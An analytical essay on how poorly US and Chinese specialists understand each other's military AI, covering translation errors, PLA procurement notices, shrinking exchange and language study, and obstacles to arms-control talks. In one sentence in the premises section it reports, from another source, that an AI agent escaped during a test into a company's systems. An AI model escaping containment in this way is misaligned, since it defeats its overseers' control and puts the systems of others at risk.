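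Kulacki (2006), in *Lost in translation*, found the original line at the end of a 2004 article in a Chinese aerospace journal, written by three instructors at an army missile academy. In Kulacki's corrected translation, they advise that China "should actively develop antisatellite weapons" and watch international progress on arms control in space, so that it can decide in time how to respond.

The American translator wrote "will" for 应, which means "should" and also appears in the 2021 position paper. The translator also changed "arms control" to "military use of space" and left out the last part of the sentence, about deciding how to respond. These errors turned three teachers' advice into a description of Chinese policy and removed their view that the policy should depend partly on negotiations.

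In January 2007, less than a year after Kulacki's article, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. The Air Force had been right that China was developing such weapons, even though this source did not prove it. Kulacki had also found signs of Chinese work on lasers against satellites, in articles that American analysts seemed to have overlooked. The correct translation gave no reason to worry less about these weapons, but it would have been more useful to a diplomat, because it showed that some Chinese military instructors saw arms control as an alternative worth keeping open. The three instructors could not commit their government to that view, but an American could have asked Chinese officials whether they shared it.

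Kulacki also describes how such errors spread. Chinese analysts read American reports and respond in Chinese military journals, which American analysts then read as fresh evidence. In one case, an American commission on space security quoted a magazine essay by a junior Chinese officer as a sign of Chinese strategy. The officer had taken the essay's claims about American weaknesses from American sources, including Pentagon reviews.

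### What journals and procurement notices added

Chinese leaders present AI as a source of strength in speeches and parades, but journals that publish PLA-affiliated researchers contain more about what could go wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles and news items from January 2024 to July 2025, including work from 16 such journals. Most of the research concerns the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. The writers want AI to connect and speed up these steps.

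Chinese writers on military AI also worry about the technology. Some complain that the PLA lacks data from real combat or that officers do not understand AI. Others warn that an AI system could invent facts or trap its users in an "information cocoon" where they see only what it selects. Some expect machines to make mistakes so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to look for them. One group of researchers suggests lending military personnel to large civilian construction projects so that they can practice working with AI.

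The review also suggests that much of the PLA's progress is still conceptual. Wang and colleagues found reports of units using AI to manage supplies, but only concepts for using it to speed up battlefield decisions or coordinate groups of drones. Secret programs could be further ahead.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found that many Chinese experts had misgivings about putting untrustworthy AI into military systems, contrary to what some Americans assumed. They also worried that the PLA's standards and testing were not rigorous enough. The Americans who discussed testing standards in Thailand in 2024 were therefore raising a problem that Chinese specialists had already identified.

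Wang and colleagues found little in the PLA literature about escalation, AI that escapes human control, or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They suggest these could be blind spots and good subjects for talks. But they also offer innocent explanations, including that the PLA discusses these topics in secret journals or leaves them to civilian scholars.

The choice of journals may be another reason the review found little discussion of nuclear escalation. Nearly all 16 specialize in engineering, with titles such as *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, and an American journal of missile engineering would also publish little on the subject. The review left out *China Military Science*, where one would expect the subject to come up, but it did include *PLA Daily*, so the selection of sources does not fully explain the gap. At least one group of PLA scholars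 did argue that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country", presumably the United States, to intervene abroad.

Procurement notices are more specific than articles because a company has to know what to build. Probasco and colleagues used notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many notices concerned finding ships and submarines, which the PLA would need to do in a war over Taiwan. In another, the PLA requested a system to produce deepfakes from a library of video, sound and text in at least ten languages.

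The requests that matter most for crisis communication are probably those for software that collects news, social media and business data and predicts how political events will develop. If Chinese commanders came to rely on such software, an American statement meant to calm a crisis might first reach them as one item in a machine's summary. Probasco and colleagues conclude that Washington may need new ways of sending signals. The two governments could also discuss this without revealing how either side's system works. They could agree, for example, that certain messages will always go to a person in full.

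China officially opposes putting weapons in space, yet in the notices the PLA asked for algorithms to detect "space targets" and calculate satellites' orbits. The word translated as "targets", 目标, can mean a target for attack or just an object, and 目标检测 is the ordinary Chinese term for object detection, the task of finding things in an image. Probasco and colleagues point out this ambiguity themselves. Some of the notices may concern weapons, while others may only concern tracking satellites, which every space power does.

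*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a related CSET study, counted 2,857 AI-related contracts awarded to 1,560 organizations over the same two years. Only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still led, but with so many occasional suppliers, it would be hard to separate military AI from the civilian industry that Cai Cuihong wants to protect.

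None of these notices proves that a system works or that a unit uses it. Many offered small sums and required results within three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. An American planner who treated the notices as an inventory of working systems would overestimate the PLA and might buy weapons to counter systems that do not exist.

### What machine translation solves

The CIA's argument that people could rely on machine translation was premature in 2013, but it is much stronger now. Probasco and colleagues translated their notices with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model released in 2025, and checked the translations they used against the Chinese originals. Translating the notices by hand would have taken a team years. Newer models are better still, and they can explain why a term is ambiguous if the reader knows to ask.

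Machine translation might sometimes improve on published human translations. Probasco and colleagues quote an English version of a Chinese government statement in which AI supports "military deduction", but the Chinese term, 军事推演, means wargaming or simulation. A current language model would probably translate the term correctly.

AI can also help find texts. In 2006 Kulacki searched CNKI for articles that mentioned both lasers and antisatellite weapons, and found 50 from a single year, one in which the Pentagon had relied on press reports. An AI agent could now read all 50 and follow up their references in an afternoon. But it can search only the archives its user has access to, and it may miss a paper that describes the same technology in unfamiliar terms.

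Judging a text's authority is harder. In January 2001 two Hong Kong newspapers reported that China was developing a "parasite satellite" that could attach itself to an enemy satellite and destroy it. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated the stories for American intelligence, and the Pentagon mentioned the weapon in its 2003 and 2004 reports on China's military. Kulacki traced the stories to the website of a self-described military enthusiast in a small town in Anhui province. The same site described a "scaring bow" that would fool fighter pilots into thinking an enemy had aimed at them. The enthusiast later cited American concern about the satellite as proof it was real.

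Better translation would not have prevented this mistake, because the problem was in the source. Morris wants Congress to move the government's translation service to the Library of Congress so that scholars can use it again, and argues that only human analysts can reliably weigh authors and institutions. Morris may be underestimating current AI. The newspapers had copied whole passages from the website, and an AI agent could probably find the match quickly. It would have more trouble telling whether a colonel's column reflects the commander's views, since that can depend on careers and rivalries that the PLA keeps secret. Experienced human analysts often lack that information too.

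Neither a language model nor the Library of Congress can supply a text that the PLA has not released, and Morris concedes that outsiders cannot persuade the PLA to publish. A public service would still help universities that cannot afford commercial databases and let scholars check the translations officials use.

### Are the texts only propaganda?

The party controls what Chinese soldiers may publish, so it is reasonable to doubt whether any of this writing is candid. Wang and colleagues have this doubt about newspapers, which promote the party's positions and may leave out embarrassing weaknesses, but they consider the academic journals less affected.

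The texts contain too many complaints to exist only to impress foreigners. For years the PLA has used the phrase "five incapables" for officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. One procurement notice sought portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, which does not help China's image either. The notices have since disappeared from the internet, which also suggests that the PLA did not mean them for foreigners, though some may have expired.

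Chinese writers may have their own motives for admitting the PLA's weaknesses. A researcher who warns that the PLA lacks data, for example, may be hoping for a grant to collect more. Chinese authors covered in CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* often cite the American lead as a reason to invest more, just as American authors cite China's progress. A claim is therefore more reliable if it appears in several kinds of text, especially if the writers have different interests. The concern about weak officers passes this test fairly well, since PLA writers complain about the problem, researchers propose training to correct it, and units ask companies for software that would help officers make decisions.

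Propaganda is also evidence of what leaders want their own forces to believe. If *PLA Daily* began to warn about accidental escalation, the warnings would matter even if its writers were following orders, because junior officers would learn that it was safe to raise the subject.

Published doctrine is a less certain guide to what China would do in a war. Morris has seen Americans playing China in wargames attack civilians or launch nuclear weapons early in a conflict, although the PLA's textbooks and past behavior are more cautious. Reading the textbooks might have restrained them. But those books are old, and China has since expanded its nuclear forces so quickly that specialists disagree about whether its strategy has changed. A player who followed the 2013 edition closely could overestimate the PLA's restraint today.

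## How few specialists each country has on the other

To judge how far to trust a thirteen-year-old military textbook, an analyst has to know the army that wrote it. An analyst of military AI needs to understand the other country's language and politics, military affairs, and machine learning. Few people have all three skills, because each takes years to learn. The US State Department's language school allots diplomats 88 weeks of full-time study to reach a professional level in Mandarin. The National Interest's *No Easy Task* notes that this leaves less time for the other skills needed to understand armed forces. A team can divide the skills among its members, as long as each knows enough about the others' subjects to notice a mistake.

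### One skill out of three

Suppose an American who reads Chinese well but has no technical training finds an article in which PLA engineers describe software that recognizes warships with 98% accuracy. The American warns Washington that Chinese missiles can now pick out an aircraft carrier. A machine-learning specialist would have asked where the test pictures came from. If the engineers also trained the software on those pictures, it could do much worse at recognizing a real ship in bad weather.

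A naval officer who knows little about China could misjudge the PLA's software for advising commanders. American forces use Maven to help an experienced staff work faster, and the officer might assume that the PLA wants the same thing. But the PLA complains that some of its officers cannot judge a situation, one of its "five incapables", and its units have asked companies for software to help them decide. Officers who doubt their own judgment may be quicker to accept a machine's label, so the same program could be more dangerous on a Chinese frigate than on an American destroyer.

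Software that steers a drone through jamming needs far less computing power than the most advanced AI models, and its quality depends more on recordings of real jamming and trials with real units. The PLA could therefore be ahead in that software and years behind in something else. An engineer who knows only machine learning might miss this and take McGuire's estimate that the United States leads China in AI by about eight months to mean that the PLA is eight months behind too.

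Chinese specialists can make the same kinds of mistake. An engineer in Beijing with good English but little knowledge of American politics could read one senator's bill as government policy.

### The supply of Americans who know China

Nobody seems to have published a count of the Americans who analyze Chinese military AI, and many of them presumably work for intelligence agencies or contractors that would not release one. *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?* (War on the Rocks, 2015), by the analyst Peter Mattis, gives a rough idea of how small the field of PLA specialists was. It told beginners to start with three former military officers, one each for China's army, navy and air force, and named four more specialists "among many others". Mattis wrote that most of the best work came from government-funded research centers, defense companies and military colleges. Interest in China has grown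 since then, but specialists who also understand machine learning must still be a small part of the field.

The supply of new specialists is easier to measure. The number of Americans studying in mainland China fell from more than 11,000 in 2018–19 to 211 in 2021–22, when the pandemic had almost closed the border, according to The Star's *Number of Americans studying in mainland China falls sharply* (2023). It had recovered only to 1,749 by 2023–24, the latest exact figure in The PIE News' *US to face “critical shortage” of expertise on China* (2026). That was about one in 170 Americans who studied abroad that year. China ranked 30th among their destinations, according to Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026).

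Fewer students are learning Chinese in the United States as well. The Modern Language Association's *Enrollments in Languages Other Than English* reports that college enrollment in Chinese fell by 14.3% in the five years to fall 2021, the date of its latest count. Pinyin.info, a website about written Chinese, suggests that enrollment has dropped further since. Axios' *College students bid adieu to foreign language classes* (2023) reported that colleges had 105 fewer Chinese programs than in 2016.

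The table compares these numbers with the number of Chinese students in the United States. The figures for Chinese students come from Childs's *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026) and Huxiu's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026) ("Number of students going to America falls to a six-year low, worrying American scientists").

| Group | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
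| Americans studying in mainland China | More than 11,000 (2018–19) | 1,749 (2023–24) |
| Graduate enrollments in Chinese at US colleges | 1,266 (2016) | 892 (2021) |
| Chinese undergraduates in the United States | About 148,000 (2019–20) | 74,594 (2025–26) |
| Chinese graduate students in the United States | About 137,000 (2019–20) | 114,043 (2025–26) |

*America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), by the American nonprofit US-China Education Trust (USCET), estimates that fewer than 2,000 Americans a year now study in China, most of them undergraduates on short programs. USCET consulted more than 50 organizations and individuals in both countries about the decline. If the decline continues, USCET expects a critical shortage of China specialists within a decade, as those who lived in China retire.

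More Americans are learning Chinese in Taiwan, which had a record number of American students in 2024–25. They can become fluent there, but they see much less of how Communist Party institutions work. USCET is also concerned with the social sciences and humanities, so even the recovery it wants would supply only one of the three skills.

The United States has plenty of Chinese speakers. About 1% of Americans, or more than three million people, speak a Chinese language at home, according to Education Week (2026). But many of them have relatives in China, which can be a problem if they want to work with classified documents.

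### Obstacles for Americans who have lived in China

An American needs a security clearance to read classified documents. Investigators look at an applicant's foreign relatives, friends and long stays abroad, because another government could use them to pressure the applicant. Anyone who has lived in China long enough to understand it will have some of these ties.

The investigators' concern is reasonable. Chinese intelligence officers befriended Glenn Duffie Shriver in Shanghai after he finished college, and paid him $70,000 while he applied for jobs at the State Department and the CIA. An American court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2011. USCET accepts that Chinese agents have approached American students and recruited a few, and wants universities to warn students about this before they leave.

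Fear of losing a clearance may nevertheless do more damage than the rules. Rosie Levine, USCET's director, told The PIE News that there is no "clear evidence" that experience in China hurts an applicant's chances. But many students avoid programs there as a precaution, and the government cannot find enough people with firsthand experience. Clearances can also take longer for people who have studied in China, which puts off applicants who have other offers. USCET wants departments to explain in more detail which kinds of contact raise concerns. This would take little effort and would not oblige them to clear anyone they distrust.

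A security clearance does not always allow a US diplomat to work in China. The Japan Times (2024) described a diplomat named Wong, who grew up in a Chinese-speaking home, studied in China, graduated from West Point and served with the army in the Balkans. When he joined the foreign service, its security officers banned him from working in China. By his account, they wrongly cited a possible "foreign preference". Wong knew both China and the military, and the ban kept him out of the country where that knowledge was most useful. In 2023 the State Department announced that it would stop attaching such bans to new clearances.

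Students also have less help getting to China. USCET lists several federal programs that have not operated there since the pandemic, including the Fulbright and Boren fellowships and the Peace Corps. Some American states have restricted their public universities' dealings with China so tightly that universities have cancelled study trips and banned orders of Chinese books and datasets. A scholar at one of these universities could have trouble both visiting China and obtaining the PLA's writing.

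China also refuses visas to some scholars because of their subject, and a few well-publicized bans on leaving the country have frightened others. USCET says, however, that incidents involving American students and scholars are extremely rare. Chinese universities are more cautious about hosting Americans now that the government warns them about spies. A student who proposed to interview PLA engineers about drones would almost certainly not get the interviews, so time in China is useful for learning how the party and its institutions work rather than for studying weapons.

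At the September 2026 summit, Xi said China would welcome 100,000 American students for exchanges (Pak, 2026, *Xi said China would welcome American students for exchanges. What's the reality?*). Some American China specialists doubt that the benefits outweigh the risks (Ng, 2026, *Should young Americans study in China?*). The trips that China began subsidizing in 2023 mostly lasted one to three weeks, and USCET expects them to have no direct effect on the supply of specialists for some years. A few of the trips might persuade a teenager to take up Chinese, but that teenager would need many more years of training to advise military leaders.

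The CIA opened a China Mission Center in 2021, and the State Department opened an office nicknamed China House in 2022 to coordinate China policy. In March 2025, however, the Pentagon ordered the closure of its Office of Net Assessment, which had long paid outside scholars to study how rivals think about war. The Pentagon promised to rebuild the office in another form. Two months later the White House removed more than 100 people from the National Security Council staff. No public breakdown shows how many of them worked on China. GZERO Media's *Are Russia and China trying to recruit disgruntled US federal employees?* reported that Russia and China were looking for recruits among national security staff who had lost their jobs or feared losing them.

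### Chinese specialists on the United States

Far more Chinese people have lived in the United States than Americans have lived in China, but the United States has made it harder for those closest to the PLA to visit. In 2020 Trump issued Proclamation 10043, which can bar Chinese graduate students and researchers who have studied or worked at institutions that support military-civil fusion. Huxiu reports that the United States has since refused visas to students from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

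The proclamation is meant to stop people such as graduate students in machine learning from taking home techniques that could help the PLA. It also keeps out some of the people who will later advise the PLA on what American engineers and officers are like. The ban can also affect people whose work has little to do with weapons. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, carried the story of Lian, who had studied economic statistics and hoped to work on Wall Street until the United States revoked his visa under the ban.

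The administration also threatened wider cancellations in 2025. It shelved them after Trump and Xi spoke by phone in June, according to Egypt Independent. Even so, Caixin reported that Chinese students received 40,034 of the main type of student visa between May and August that year, 34% fewer than in the same months of 2024.

KRDO's story describes Chinese employers who are wary of graduates returning from training abroad. This resembles the American clearance problem, because in both countries the experience that makes someone useful as a specialist can also make employers distrust them.

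Chinese scholars need permission for much of their contact with foreigners. Many universities hold their staff's passports and approve each trip. In 2021 Jia Qingguo, a Peking University professor on a national advisory body, publicly asked the government to relax such controls. He complained that some scholars had to get approval before meeting a foreigner, bring a colleague and write a report afterwards. In 2023 China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any document or data related to national security, which gave scholars another reason to be careful. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States.

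PLA researchers used to be less isolated. Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated in 2018 that the PLA had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to foreign universities since 2007. They went mainly to learn technology, and some hid their military connections, which is partly why Western governments became stricter. Those who worked in laboratories may have learned little about how American commanders make decisions.

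Chinese analysts can read most of what the US government publishes without leaving China. Their difficulty is closer to having too much material. Pentagon directives, senators' speeches and think tank proposals are all online, but only the directives are binding. Analysts also have to explain why Washington acts as it does. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese company 01.AI after working for American technology firms, blames the habits of Silicon Valley. Chen and Chen, in *Chinese and US experts agree*, quote Lee as saying that Washington came to believe "one country will squash other countries", as one company does to its competitors. This may describe some American officials fairly well, but it leaves out their fear of the PLA, which would exist without Silicon Valley. A Chinese planner who relied on Lee's account would therefore misjudge what might reassure them.

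### What each side believes, and the facts

Sam Bresnick, one of the researchers who studied the PLA's procurement notices, found that people in Washington tended to believe that China was catching up with the United States in military AI or had pulled ahead, and that it cared less about the risks. He asked people in government and industry why they believed this, and told Lawfare, "I was never quite satisfied with the answers I got."

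The CSET study that followed describes Chinese experts' misgivings, and these are evidence against the second belief, at least among people who write about defense. They are weaker evidence against the first, because American experts also complain about their own military's progress, and an army can have serious problems and still catch up.

American claims about Chinese spending were easier to check. By 2019 people in Washington were repeating that the Chinese government put tens of billions of dollars a year into AI research. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold, also of CSET, examined Chinese budget documents and estimated that it had probably spent a few billion in 2018. They had only low to moderate confidence in their estimate but were more confident that the popular figure was wrong.

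The American public also overestimated China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a survey in which 52% of Americans rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46% said the same of their own country's. The results came out in 2019, when American research was stronger by most measures. Respondents rated each country separately, so the survey doesn't show how many would have ranked China first.

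Survey evidence gives some support to the idea that Chinese people worry less about AI. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities. Eighty percent agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and only 7.5% disagreed. But a student can be optimistic about AI in medicine and still oppose its use in missiles. According to a Tsinghua CISS publication, outsiders often overlook China's willingness to discuss AI safety. That willingness is real, but it reveals little about how the PLA tests its weapons.

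Older surveys measured hostility. In 2013 the Carnegie Endowment reported that most of the people it surveyed were not hawkish or adversarial toward the other country. Its *Perception and Misperception in American and Chinese Views of the Other* (2015) used surveys of the public and elites to examine how such beliefs might affect policy. Relations have become much worse since then, and neither work was about AI.

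A better test would be to ask officials on both sides questions with known answers. For example, Americans could be asked whether China's defense ministry commands the PLA, and Chinese officials whether Directive 3000.09 bans autonomous weapons. The answer to both is no. Nobody appears to have tested the people who work on military AI this way, so the evidence of mistaken beliefs comes from scattered cases, which don't show how common those beliefs are.

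### How a small field magnifies mistakes

When few people can judge a source, an unimportant one can become famous. In 1999 two PLA colonels published *Unrestricted Warfare*, a book about how a weaker country might use finance, computer attacks and other means against a stronger one. An American publisher later subtitled its translation "China's Master Plan to Destroy America". Mattis doubts the credibility of analysts who prefer this book to the *Science of Military Strategy*. The colonels wrote as individuals, whereas 35 researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences produced the strategy textbook and coordinated it with the relevant parts of the PLA.

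High-level plans can get too much attention because they are short and easy to find in English. CSET warns in its review of 58 Chinese journal articles from 2016 to 2020 that such plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice. Far fewer people can use the articles, because reading them requires knowing Chinese and being able to follow the engineering.

Individual experts can also have too much influence. Mattis advised readers to be suspicious of any work on the PLA that did not at least acknowledge the three former officers. That was a sensible way to screen out amateurs, but if the three shared a mistake, the rule would have helped it spread. The National Interest also notes that English-language reports cite retired PLA officers and military academics more than senior commanders. Retired officers are easier to meet, and some attend the same unofficial dialogues year after year.

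China's best-known example of a leader who has studied the United States is Wang Huning, now one of the seven most senior party leaders. As a young professor in 1988, Wang spent about six months in the United States and then wrote *America Against America*, a book about the country's strengths and social divisions. Few other top leaders have studied American society so closely. Outsiders cannot tell how much Xi relies on Wang's view of the country, but any advice Wang gives him may rest partly on a visit made before the internet was widely used.

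Mistakes then spread by copying, which is how the story of the "parasite satellite" got from an enthusiast's website into the Pentagon's reports. In a large field, someone would probably have checked the first story. Mattis adds that people give too much weight to the first information they receive, so a later correction has less effect than the original claim.

Analysts who lack information about a rival often assume it thinks as they do. Morris calls this mirror-imaging, and thinks it explains why Americans playing China in wargames sometimes escalate so quickly. They ask what they would do in China's position instead of what a PLA commander would do. Morris also expects the US government to make worst-case assumptions about Chinese intentions as it gets less information.

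Overestimating a rival can be as dangerous as mirror-imaging. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said that the CIA had meant to hit a nearby arms agency and had used outdated maps. China's government rejected this explanation, and many Chinese people could not believe that such an advanced military would make such a basic mistake.

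If American officers overestimate the PLA's AI software, they will be less willing to believe that a Chinese drone malfunctioned. An engineer who had read the PLA's complaints about its own testing would find the malfunction much easier to believe, and could explain why to the officers.

### What the intelligence agencies may know

American agencies intercept messages, photograph bases and recruit sources, and they publish little of what they learn. The government may therefore know more about China than the shortage of public experts suggests. Morris, who has worked with secret material at RAND and the Department of Defense, says that classified intelligence on China remains strong and fills some of the gaps. For example, General Milley made his October 2020 call because of intelligence reports that Chinese leaders feared an attack, which PLA textbooks would not have revealed in time.

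The agencies also miss things. In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that China had tested a weapon that circled the globe before descending toward its target. Morris writes that its sophistication surprised intelligence officials, though better access to Chinese texts would not necessarily have warned them. China also killed or imprisoned at least 18 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, according to a 2017 *New York Times* report.

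Intelligence agencies are usually better at finding a weapon than at explaining how an officer would interpret its failure. Morris warns that analysts can prefer a document merely because it is secret, and that this can act as "blinders" when they study how China thinks about war. Classified work also builds on published Chinese texts, so the agencies are worse off too when those texts disappear.

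US intelligence agencies hire from the same small group of China specialists as other employers. A student who stays out of China to protect a future security clearance may join the CIA with a background that is easier to check but a weaker understanding of the country. Even when the agencies do know something, an American delegate usually can't cite an intercepted message to correct a Chinese counterpart.

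### Whether China knows the United States better

Chinese scholars probably understand the United States better than American scholars understand China. China had 254,458 students in the United States in 2025–26, according to Childs, or about 145 for every American who studied in mainland China in 2023–24. Nearly a quarter of these Chinese students were recent graduates in temporary jobs, where they may learn more about American life than they would in a classroom. English is also far more common in China than Chinese is in the United States, and the Pentagon publishes rules for which the PLA has no public equivalent.

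That knowledge may not reach the people who need it. Most of the students will never work on security, and Proclamation 10043 excludes many of those most likely to join the PLA's laboratories. An adviser in Beijing may also find it safer to report that Washington is hostile than that it is merely disorganized, because a colleague could see the second view as naive or disloyal.

The fear of October 2020 is the clearest sign of the problem. If the American intelligence was right, Chinese leaders believed that the United States might attack when it had no plan to, even though millions of Chinese people had studied, worked or traveled there over the previous four decades. They may have had poor advice, or good advice that they didn't trust during a bitter American election campaign. In either case, an American general had to call to reassure them.

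## Whether misunderstanding or conflicting interests set the limit

The scare of October 2020 suggests a simple argument for training more specialists. If Chinese leaders had understood American politics better, General Milley might not have needed to call. Applied to military AI, the argument has four premises:

1. The United States and China share a risk that military AI will start a war neither of them wants.
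2. Talks between them can reduce that risk.
3. Poor understanding of each other keeps the talks from getting further.
4. More expertise on each side would remove that obstacle.

The argument depends on all four. If the two governments already understand each other and want incompatible things, adding specialists will improve their reports but won't lead to an agreement.

### Testing the premises

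The claim that the two countries share a risk has the most support. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, said in November that China's Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents in its water systems any more than Americans do (DiMolfetta and Robles, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*, 2026). In an example from Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during a test into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, and an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it.

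Those dangers are civilian, while the military risk is less evenly spread. Most close encounters happen near China's coast, and some Chinese analysts think a little danger discourages American patrols. Both governments want to avoid war, but they may disagree about how much danger to accept in peacetime.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is good evidence that talks can help, but the US and Soviet navies negotiated it themselves. Talks that never reach the people who command ships and drones are unlikely to help as much.

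It is much harder to test whether poor understanding blocks the talks, because a refused meeting looks the same from outside whatever the reason. One rough check is timing. The Lima pledge, the AI dialogue and the incident channel all came after the number of Americans studying in China had collapsed. Students take years to become analysts, so many of the officials behind these agreements had trained when exchange was easier, but the two governments still reached them while the supply of specialists was shrinking.

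Expertise also has to reach someone with power. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in how both countries handle AI, and the same gap affects knowledge of the other country. An analyst who has read the PLA's complaints about its own testing can't reassure anyone if no commander asks for the analyst's opinion.

### The PLA's refusals

Gregory Allen used to direct strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. In CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, he disclosed in 2022 that the Pentagon had twice asked the PLA to discuss reducing the risks of military AI, and that the PLA had refused both times to put the subject on the agenda. Meanwhile, Chinese diplomats and state media were publicly calling for international rules on military AI.

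Allen attributes the refusal to incentives. China was getting credit abroad for its appeals without having to answer questions, and the United States was already publishing its own safety policies, so the PLA could learn about them without giving anything in return. If that is right, the Pentagon's problem was that it had nothing to offer, and an American who knew China better would have predicted the refusal but not prevented it.

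Another possible explanation is that PLA officers avoided the subject because they expected to look ignorant in front of Americans. Chinese specialists have complained that PLA officers do not understand AI and that the PLA's testing is weak. If fear of embarrassment was the reason, more Chinese expertise might have made the officers more willing to talk. Nobody outside the PLA can say which explanation is correct.

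By 2026 the PLA was meeting American officials regularly again. At the defense policy talks in December 2025, the Pentagon asked for "a wider range of military-to-military communications" (U.S. Department of War, *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*). When a reporter asked in November 2026 about rumors that the American defense secretary and the commander of US forces in the Pacific would soon visit, a Chinese defense spokesperson replied that China values strategic communication with the American military (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.*, 2026).

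The level of these contacts is uneven. *From Pandemic to Purges* (2026) reports that military academics, not the defense minister, led the PLA's delegations to the main Asian security conference in Singapore in 2025 and 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, received a Chinese vice foreign minister in July 2026, Robson (2026) reported in *Stars and Stripes*.

China's defense ministry has also begun to comment on American military AI. In March 2026 its spokesperson, Jiang Bin, responded to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI by saying that people must keep control of all weapons that use AI, according to China Daily's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* quotes a sharper warning from Jiang against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death".

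The criticism is partly fair, since the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons. It also fits Allen's account, because the PLA gives up nothing by publicly criticizing another country's weapons. There is still no public record of the PLA discussing its own AI with the Pentagon.

### Why the weaker side may prefer secrecy

China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and has never published how many. This secrecy helps protect its forces, because an attacker cannot be sure of destroying them all. The PLA may think about AI in the same way. Disclosing what its drones can do would make them less of a deterrent if they are worse than Americans fear, and would help the Americans counter them if they are better.

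Some American arguments for dialogue would strengthen this worry. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, as saying that without talks Americans would lose the chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A PLA officer who read that would have good reason not to take part in talks.

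China has similar motives. Before the Geneva meeting in 2024, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the South China Morning Post (2024) that Beijing wanted to look like a responsible power and believed international discussions would give it insight and influence. When each side attends partly to learn about the other, both have a reason to send people who know little about their own side's weapons.

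Secrecy hurts the PLA too, because Americans who don't know how it tests its drones are unlikely to believe the PLA if it says one malfunctioned. Chinese specialists are better placed than Americans to convince the PLA's leaders of this, so the most useful expertise here may be Chinese knowledge of how Americans judge an accident.

### Taiwan and computer chips

In November 2024, days after Xi had affirmed human control of nuclear weapons in Lima, China's defense minister declined to meet the American defense secretary at a conference in Laos. Beijing cited American arms sales to Taiwan. Military Times (2024) reported that a senior American official doubted this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had earlier cited sanctions, the 2023 balloon incident and Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In July 2024, China had also cited arms sales when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control.

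Beijing may sincerely object to the arms sales or may be using them as a pretext, but neither looks like a misunderstanding. China knows that American law commits the United States to providing Taiwan with defensive weapons, and the United States knows that China will protest. Specialists can still help with timing, for instance by warning officials not to schedule a meeting about drone accidents for the week after an arms sale. The sales are also less of an obstacle to agreements between the two countries' leaders. Xi agreed to the Lima statement even though the sales were continuing.

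American limits on selling China advanced AI chips complicate cooperation in a different way, because they directly affect AI. A Chinese official can reasonably ask why a government that wants to discuss the safety of China's AI is also trying to slow its development. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published after the Geneva talks, reported that many Chinese experts considered the American approach to them disingenuous, or a way to lock China into second place. These experts saw the risks of AI as distant, while the chip controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

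Better knowledge of Washington would not have dispelled this suspicion. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said publicly that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The Chinese experts had understood the policy correctly. They may have been wrong only in concluding that the American concern about AI accidents was insincere.

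MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping chips out of the safety talks. They also warn against using the talks to press China to give up open models, because China would see this as another attempt to hold it back. Leaving chips out is easier for the United States to accept, since it keeps the controls on chips in place.

Xiao criticizes both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks, but it is also expanding sanctions and treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies in the summer of 2026. Beijing has called for substantive technical exchanges but has not published an agenda or goals, so the Americans have proposed many of the topics. China could publish both quickly, which would leave foreign specialists with much less to guess about.

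Writing about misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, Xiao also says the main obstacles are "less technical than political". That probably applies even more strongly to weapons. The remark carries some weight because Xiao helps run an expert dialogue and would benefit from the opposite conclusion.

### If better knowledge confirms the fear

Mistakes can make a rival look better than it is, and Allen gives an example. Michael Wooldridge, an AI researcher at Oxford, wrote in a book that China's public diplomacy on military AI was encouraging. Someone who knew about the PLA's two refusals would have been less hopeful. The argument for expertise depends on most mistakes making a rival look worse than it is.

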